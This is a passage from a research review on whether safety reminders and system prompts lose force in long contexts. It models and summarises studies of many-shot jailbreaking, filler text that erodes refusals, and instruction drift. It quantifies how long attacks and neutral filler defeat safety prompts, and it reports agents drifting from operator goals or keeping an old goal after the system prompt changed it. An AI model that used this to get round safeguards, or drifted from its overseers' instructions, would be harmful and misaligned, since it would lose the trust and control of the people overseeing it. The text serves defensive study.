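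A λ of about 0.99 would allow for Claude's late gains. But a refusal placed before 32 demonstrations would then keep over 70% of its weight, while in Llama it seems to have lost more than 90%. Earlier context may lose weight at different rates in the two models. Even for Claude alone, a single λ fits badly, because the early gains were much larger than a λ of 0.99 would produce.

A learner could also forget quickly at first and then more slowly. Suppose that the weight of an item k places from the end is 1/k. The evidence from N demonstrations is then

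d(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N),

which is close to d(ln N + 0.58). Recent text has a strong advantage, but the total has no cap, and it grows logarithmically, as much of the jailbreaking data suggests. This learner ranks the three positions correctly, though it predicts an effect of 0.2 nats in the middle, where the measured effect is 0.9.

For such a learner, a final reminder only delays the crossover. With a = 6 and d = 1, the unwanted behaviour takes over at the 227th demonstration without a reminder, and at about the 34,000th with a 5-nat reminder that always comes last. At 350 tokens per demonstration, 34,000 demonstrations take up about 12 million tokens, well beyond a one-million-token context window.

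Reminders at a constant rate would have more effect in the long run, because the evidence on both sides would grow with ln N. The log odds would change by roughly (d − ρr) ln N, so the threshold would again be ρ* = d/r. Whether older copies of a reminder are worth keeping therefore depends on how forgetting slows down.

### Reminders as commands

A late reminder may also work because the model treats it as a command rather than as evidence about what kind of assistant it is. A model that obeys the latest command would do so whether it had seen 10 demonstrations or 10,000. This explanation fits the closing warning better than it fits the refusal in SafeEnd, which contains no command.

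A strong enough final reminder should work against an attack of any length, whether the model is a command-follower or the discounting learner, so we can't easily distinguish the two just by testing longer attacks. A better test changes only the authority of the message and keeps its words and position the same.

In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models harmless software tasks with conflicting instructions, such as different styles for naming the same fields, and collected nearly 1.9 million replies. They put an instruction from the operator, who deploys the model, either in the system message or, in the same words, in a user message with a label attributing it to the operator. They also varied whether it came before or after the conflicting instruction.

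The table shows the ranges for each model family, as shares of the replies that followed one of the conflicting instructions. The middle column covers conflicts between user messages, tool results and saved notes.

| Models | Later of two instructions wins | Operator's instruction wins when it comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 69–89% | 6–17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60–81% | 12–42% |
| gpt-oss | 51–58% | 63–76% |

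Qwen 3 mostly follows the later instruction, even when it conflicts with the operator's, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly follow the operator. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to rank the developer's messages, which carried the operator's instruction in this test, above the user's. The two families also use different chat formats, so training may not explain the whole difference.

An instruction's position and the role of the message containing it both mattered in gpt-oss. When the operator's instruction came last, it won about 88% of the time in a developer message and 54% to 63% of the time as labelled text in a user message. The wording and order were the same, so the role alone added about 1.4 to 1.8 nats to the log-odds of winning. Moving the instruction from first to last raised its win rate by 12 to 20 percentage points.

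But a privileged role doesn't always help. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, every model followed an operator's instruction at the start less often when it was in the system message than when it was in labelled user text. Laddha and colleagues note that the software also puts descriptions of the available tools in the system message, so the instruction's position within that message may be part of the cause.

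The researchers also found that when both conflicting instructions were in one message, models followed the first one 72% to 95% of the time. A reminder at the end of a user's long message may therefore have less effect than the same reminder in its own message. In Qwen 3, the later instruction's advantage was 17 to 29 percentage points smaller when both instructions came before the task. The researchers suggest that a line after the task may read as a correction to it. SafeEnd and the closing warning both come after the question, so they may benefit from that position as well as from being recent.

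These conflicts involved a few instructions and no long run of demonstrations. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) gave 13 models an instruction in the first user message, such as to answer in Russian, followed by up to 50 turns in which the assistant did something else, such as answering in French. If examples couldn't weaken the instruction, the number of turns wouldn't affect whether models followed it.

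Most models followed the instruction much less often as contrary turns accumulated, but the number of turns this took varied widely. On tasks that required full replies, GPT-5.2 without reasoning followed the instruction half the time or less after 43 contrary turns, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B after 22, and Hermes-4 70B after one. When the instruction was to repeat a fixed phrase, Llama 3.3 70B still followed it 95% of the time after 50 turns, while GPT-5.2 fell to half or less after one. Because the instruction always came first, each contrary turn also pushed it further from the reply, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the examples from the effect of distance.

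The results suggest that some of an instruction's strength comes from training. Camassa and Shiller compared versions of OLMo 3.1 32B from three stages of training and found that preference training improved its resistance to the contrary turns the most. The content of an instruction also mattered. On average, models complied 32% of the time when told to keep saying that they love being helpful, and 18% of the time when given the opposite instruction. Models are already trained towards the behaviour in a safety reminder, so it may remain effective for longer than an arbitrary instruction.

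Written reasoning also helped both models tested with it. On tasks with full replies, it raised the average rate of following the instruction from 57% to 92% for GPT-5.2 and from 4% to 60% for Hermes-4 70B. In some cases, though, Hermes correctly reasoned that it should follow the instruction but then gave the answer that the examples showed.

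## Do reminders weaken in long contexts that contain no opposing evidence?

In most many-shot experiments, researchers lengthen the context by adding adversarial demonstrations. The opposing evidence and the amount of text grow together, so either could explain why a reminder stops working. Researchers can separate the two by adding neutral text instead, such as chapters of a book. The log-odds sum then predicts no change, because the numbers of demonstrations and reminders stay the same. Dilution predicts that the reminder will still lose influence, because the model spreads its attention over more text.

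### How attention is divided

A transformer has many attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens into the token the model is processing. A head gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to 100%. With n tokens and scores e₁ to eₙ, the share of token i is

exp(eᵢ)/(exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + … + exp(eₙ)).

The head's output is an average of what the tokens contain, weighted by these shares.

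If all attention scores are equal, a 50-token reminder gets 5% of the attention in a context of 1,000 tokens and 0.05% in one of 100,000. If the software adds the reminder once per 1,000 tokens, the copies together get 5% of the attention at any length.

Heads usually favour some tokens over others. Suppose that every reminder token scores g higher than the rest of the text, and that reminders make up a fraction f of the context. Their share is then

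f × e^g/(f × e^g + 1 − f).

The length of the context matters only through f, so a constant rate keeps its share whatever g is.

| Extra score, g | One reminder in 1,000 tokens | One in 100,000 | One in 1 million | One per 1,000 tokens, any length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.05% | 0.005% | 5% |
| 2 | 28% | 0.4% | 0.04% | 28% |
| 5.7 | 94% | 13% | 1.5% | 94% |

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that a fixed piece of text's share of attention must shrink toward zero as the context grows. If δ is the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores and n is the number of tokens, no token's share can exceed e^δ/n, and δ has an upper limit in any transformer with a finite vocabulary. In Gemma 2B, a small model, the gap averaged 5.7 across heads on about 4,000 tokens of computer code, so the last row of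 the table is close to the best case for an average head. The widest gap was 14.8, which would let one token hold half of a head's attention among 2.6 million others. Some heads could therefore, in principle, keep giving a reminder much of their attention throughout any current context window.

Developers could also change the softmax function. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) considers a version for very long contexts that multiplies every score by s × ln n, where n is the number of tokens in the context and s is a constant. A token with an extra score of g then has n^(sg) times the weight of any other token. If sg is greater than 1, that token's share of the attention grows with the length of the context instead of shrinking.

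A reminder that receives a smaller share of attention doesn't necessarily have less influence. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that a layer can discard the content of irrelevant tokens, leaving an average that depends only on the relevant ones. A later step that rescales the activations can then restore the weakened signal. In the coin-flip experiments by Gupta and colleagues, attention was also a poor indicator of how the models used the evidence. Attention shares alone therefore can't show whether dilution weakens the effect of reminders on a model's behaviour.

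### Neutral text after a system prompt

The most direct test is in *Constitutional Adapters*. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) attacked Qwen3.5-4B with fixed jailbreak templates, which succeeded 56% of the time without a system prompt. A short safety prompt reduced this to about 36% (a drop of 0.8 nats in log-odds), and a long summary of Anthropic's published principles for Claude reduced it to about 13% (2.2 nats).

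They then put up to 65,536 tokens from a 1908 book about horses between the system prompt and the attack. The system prompt's protection shrank as the filler grew. Eventually the model resisted the attack less often with a system prompt than with the same filler and no system prompt.

This tests dilution because the opposing evidence stayed constant as the context grew. The attack was the same at every length, and the filler, a book about horses, contains no demonstrations of harmful compliance. But the filler also moved the system prompt further from the model's reply, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that distance from the effect of the amount of competing text. Lowet and Kurzeja don't report a test with a copy of the prompt after the filler, which would help separate these effects, or one with copies every few thousand tokens, which would test reminders at a constant rate.

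Steering towards refusal kept working at all the lengths tested, and so did small add-ons that Lowet and Kurzeja trained on synthetic stories and advice about ethical behaviour. Both kinds of intervention act at every token position, so neutral text can't dilute their effect. The result fits the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, in which steering shifts the log odds by a constant amount, like a change of prior. However, one type of add-on lowered the model's score on a coding test from 46% to between 24% and 27%.

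Dilution alone can't explain why the model did worse with the system prompt than without it. Let b be the log odds of a successful attack without the prompt, r the amount by which the prompt lowers them at full weight, and w the fraction of that weight that remains after the filler. The log odds with the prompt are then b − wr, which rises towards b as w falls from 1 to 0 but never exceeds it. A prompt that makes attacks more likely to succeed must have a negative weight or change how the model interprets the text after it. The experiment doesn't show which.

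The model's resistance without a system prompt also changed with the length of the filler. It blocked 45% of attacks with no filler, 53% with 8,192 tokens and 36% with 65,536. Long neutral text can therefore affect behaviour that comes from training as well as behaviour that comes from a prompt.

The results of this test may not generalise far. Only one in four of Qwen3.5-4B's layers uses full softmax attention, so the calculation above describes only part of the model. Lowet and Kurzeja also used only one family of attack templates in the test, because the filler strongly affected their other attacks even without a defence.

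### Filler that erodes safety training

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested many-shot jailbreaking with neutral text. They gave Llama and Qwen models an opening instruction, up to 128,000 tokens of examples or filler, and then one of 50 clearly harmful requests. Harmless questions and answers often raised the attack success rate as much as harmful ones did, and often more in the Llama models. Meaningless placeholder text and a single harmless example repeated hundreds of times also worked against the Llama models.

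This weakens the case that many-shot attacks work by accumulating evidence. When Anil and colleagues added demonstrations, they also lengthened the context, so a value of d fitted to their results could partly reflect a general loss of safety in long contexts.

Kim and colleagues also filled the same length with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples and found that success depended mainly on length. This result is less of a problem for the Bayesian account, because the examples had to be longer when there were fewer of them, and longer examples can each carry more evidence.

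Content still matters in other experiments. Anil and colleagues found that demonstrations about discrimination didn't produce harmful answers about deception, which length alone can't explain. Dai and Patel found that harmless demonstrations reduced harmful compliance in Llama-3.1-8B, but Kim and colleagues found that such demonstrations helped an attack on Llama models.

The opening instruction may explain part of this conflict. Kim and colleagues began their main tests with an adversarial instruction, and the models mostly resisted when they replaced it with a safe one. After an adversarial instruction, a long series of helpful answers could be evidence that the assistant is complying with it. The effect of placeholder text is harder to explain this way. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, before instruction tuning, behaved as the evidence reading predicts, becoming more vulnerable after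 harmful examples but not after harmless ones.

The success rate didn't rise steadily with length either. Under adversarial instructions, it typically peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the longest contexts. Neither steadily accumulating evidence nor steadily increasing dilution predicts that pattern.

The late rise more plausibly came from a weakening of the trained tendency to refuse than from dilution of the prompt. In the log-odds sum, this means that the term a shrinks as the context grows. Dilution is an especially poor explanation here because the adversarial instruction came first, so filler should have diluted it and weakened the attack.

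If a shrinks by only a limited amount, a constant rate of reminders above the threshold is still enough in the long run. If a keeps shrinking by c nats per 1,000 tokens, neutral text acts like weak opposing evidence, and a developer needs more than c/r reminders per 1,000 tokens to offset it. In Lowet and Kurzeja's unprompted results, the log odds of a successful attack rose by about 0.7 nats between 8,192 and 65,536 tokens, which gives a rough estimate for c of 0.012 nats per 1,000 tokens. A reminder that adds only 0.12 nats would then need to appear about once every 10,000 tokens. This calculation is new, and it assumes that the decline continues at the same rate and that old reminders keep their weight.

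Longer contexts can make models more cautious or less. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of filler to tasks for AI agents. With random tokens as filler, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%. Its final rate is given as about 10% in the paper's abstract, but as half the original level in the results section. GPT-5's rate stayed high over the lengths tested.

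The agents also became worse at harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on these fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. Some apparent refusals may therefore reflect confusion more than caution, as Hadeliya and colleagues acknowledge.

In their comparison of positions, GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast did worse on harmful tasks when filler came after the task description than when the same amount came before it. The instruction's distance from the reply therefore seems to matter, in addition to the number of competing tokens. This result is about how well the agents completed tasks, though, and distance might affect a reminder to refuse differently.

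### Drift and reminders in conversations

Language models can drift from their instructions in ordinary conversations, without any attack. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French." In each of eight rounds, they asked one copy a test question and used a program to score whether it still followed its prompt. On average over 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted significantly from its instructions within the eight rounds.

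The chatbot also began to follow the other copy's instructions, which it could infer only from that copy's messages. This looks more like learning from the context than like dilution. But Li and colleagues ruled out those instructions as the cause of the original drift, based on a separate test in which the other copy had no system prompt.

They also tracked how much attention one head in the smaller LLaMA2-7B gave to the system prompt. The prompt's share stayed almost level while the chatbot wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. If all tokens had equal scores, the share would have fallen smoothly with every new token. New text from the other speaker seems to reduce attention to the prompt more than the model's own text does, so a reminder schedule based on total tokens may not match the decline in attention well.

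To counter the drift, Li and colleagues directly increased the prompt's share of attention by raising it to a power k between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 1% becomes 10%. The chatbot then followed its prompt better, which suggests that attention affects this kind of behaviour, even if researchers learned little from it about coin flips.

One of Li and colleagues' baselines is close to a constant rate of reminders. Before each user message, the software repeated the whole system prompt with a fixed probability, so a probability of 0.5 would give about one copy every two rounds. They varied the probability and compared methods that caused a similar loss of accuracy on a general-knowledge test. Repetition worked better than the attention method in later turns and worse in early ones. A developer would hope for this pattern from a constant rate, but the conversations lasted only 16 turns,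 counting both speakers, and the repeated prompts took up a substantial part of the context window.

Dongre and colleagues argue that drift levels off instead of growing without limit. They measured drift as the divergence between a model's word probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, their reference for staying on goal. In simulated customer-service conversations, restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced this divergence by 6% to 12% on average. An AI judge's scores for alignment with the goal rose by 16% to 27%, for example from 2.7 to 3.4 out of 5 for Llama 3.1 70B.

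Their theory distinguishes between occasional and regular reminders. A simple version is

next divergence = λ × current divergence + c − δ,

where λ is below 1, c is the drift added in each turn, and δ is the effect of any reminder in that turn. If λ is 0.8 and c is 2, the divergence settles at 10 without reminders. Suppose that each reminder removes 5 units. After two reminders early in the conversation, the divergence returns towards 10, and only 11% of the last reminder's effect remains ten turns later. One reminder every five turns lowers the average divergence to 5 for as long as the reminders continue.

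The evidence that real models follow this equation is weak. Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change in divergence from one turn to the next, and took its negative slope as a sign of a force pulling the model back. But independent random values around a constant average would also give a slope of −1, because an unusually high value tends to precede a lower one. Without reminders, the fitted slopes were −0.96 for GPT-4.1 and −1.05 for Llama 3.1 70B.

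These fits come from an eight-turn writing task in which the user increasingly asked for changes that broke the original rules, so the context contained opposing instructions. Reminders lowered the estimated level at which drift settles from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but raised it from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B model. Eight turns are also too few to tell whether drift has levelled off or is still growing slowly.

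Restating instructions in every turn helps in a different kind of conversation, where the user reveals a task piece by piece. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, a 2025 study of 15 models, found that performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions arrived over several turns than when they arrived all at once. It also tested two ways of repeating the instructions. "Snowball" restates all the earlier instructions in every user turn, while "Recap" restates them once, in an extra turn at the end. The table gives average scores on four tasks.

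| Model | All at once | Piece by piece | Snowball | Recap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |

Snowball recovered 31% of the lost performance for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o. Recap recovered 44% and 52%, respectively, with only one restatement. Both methods end with a full set of instructions close to the reply, so the earlier copies in Snowball brought no visible advantage. However, Recap also gave the model one more turn to answer.

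The study calls Recap unrealistic because nobody knows in advance which turn will be the last. Software could approximate it by replacing the old summary with a new one at every turn. But dilution is unlikely to be the main problem in these conversations, because the study found that models tended to answer too early and then rely on their own mistaken answers, which remained in the context as misleading evidence.

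### Goal drift in agents

Agents can produce tens of thousands of tokens between instructions from a person. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents keep to a goal in a simulated stock-trading job. The system prompt told the agent to minimise carbon emissions, but to pursue profit first, until the fund reached a target. The agent then had to return to the original goal without another instruction.

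The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents failed to return, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted very little even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token. Almost all drift scores were substantially lower, and they rose only slightly as the message got longer. Distance from the system prompt therefore caused little drift by itself.

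In another version, the researchers kept the user's messages but replaced all the agent's replies and tool calls with random text. Drift increased with the number of these replies, as if the agents were copying the pattern. They call this only suggestive, because most of the correlations with the original drift weren't statistically significant.

The repeated-token result seems to conflict with Lowet and Kurzeja's, but the tests differ. A model can probably ignore thousands of copies of one token more easily than it can ignore a book. The trading agents also had to remember an explicit task, while Qwen3.5-4B had to resist a jailbreak. Arike and colleagues left the 64-step phases out of these follow-up tests, so their longest filler was also shorter.

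Newer agents resist pressure better but can still pick up drift from their context. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the same trading simulation to test models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. The newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps of messages urging them to abandon their goal. But when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted for 30 steps, several continued its behaviour over the next ten steps, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

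A further test changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without written reasoning consistently pursued the old goal, while GPT-5.1 switched immediately. The new goal had the authority of a system prompt, but the context after it was full of the agent's own actions toward the old goal. Accumulated examples therefore seem to be a bigger problem for these agents than context length alone. Neither study repeated the goal at regular intervals, so they don't show how many reminders would have prevented the drift.

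### Reminders in products

In its August 2025 statement *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said that ChatGPT's safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. Such degradation would reduce *a*, and a reminder can offset that loss but not repair it.

In its published system prompts from late 2025, Anthropic tells Claude that it may forget its instructions over long conversations, so Anthropic may add a reminder to the end of the user's message. This puts the reminder close to the reply, where the position tests suggest it should have the most effect. But the reminder is also in the same message as the user's text, and Laddha and colleagues found that models usually follow the earlier of two conflicting instructions within one message.
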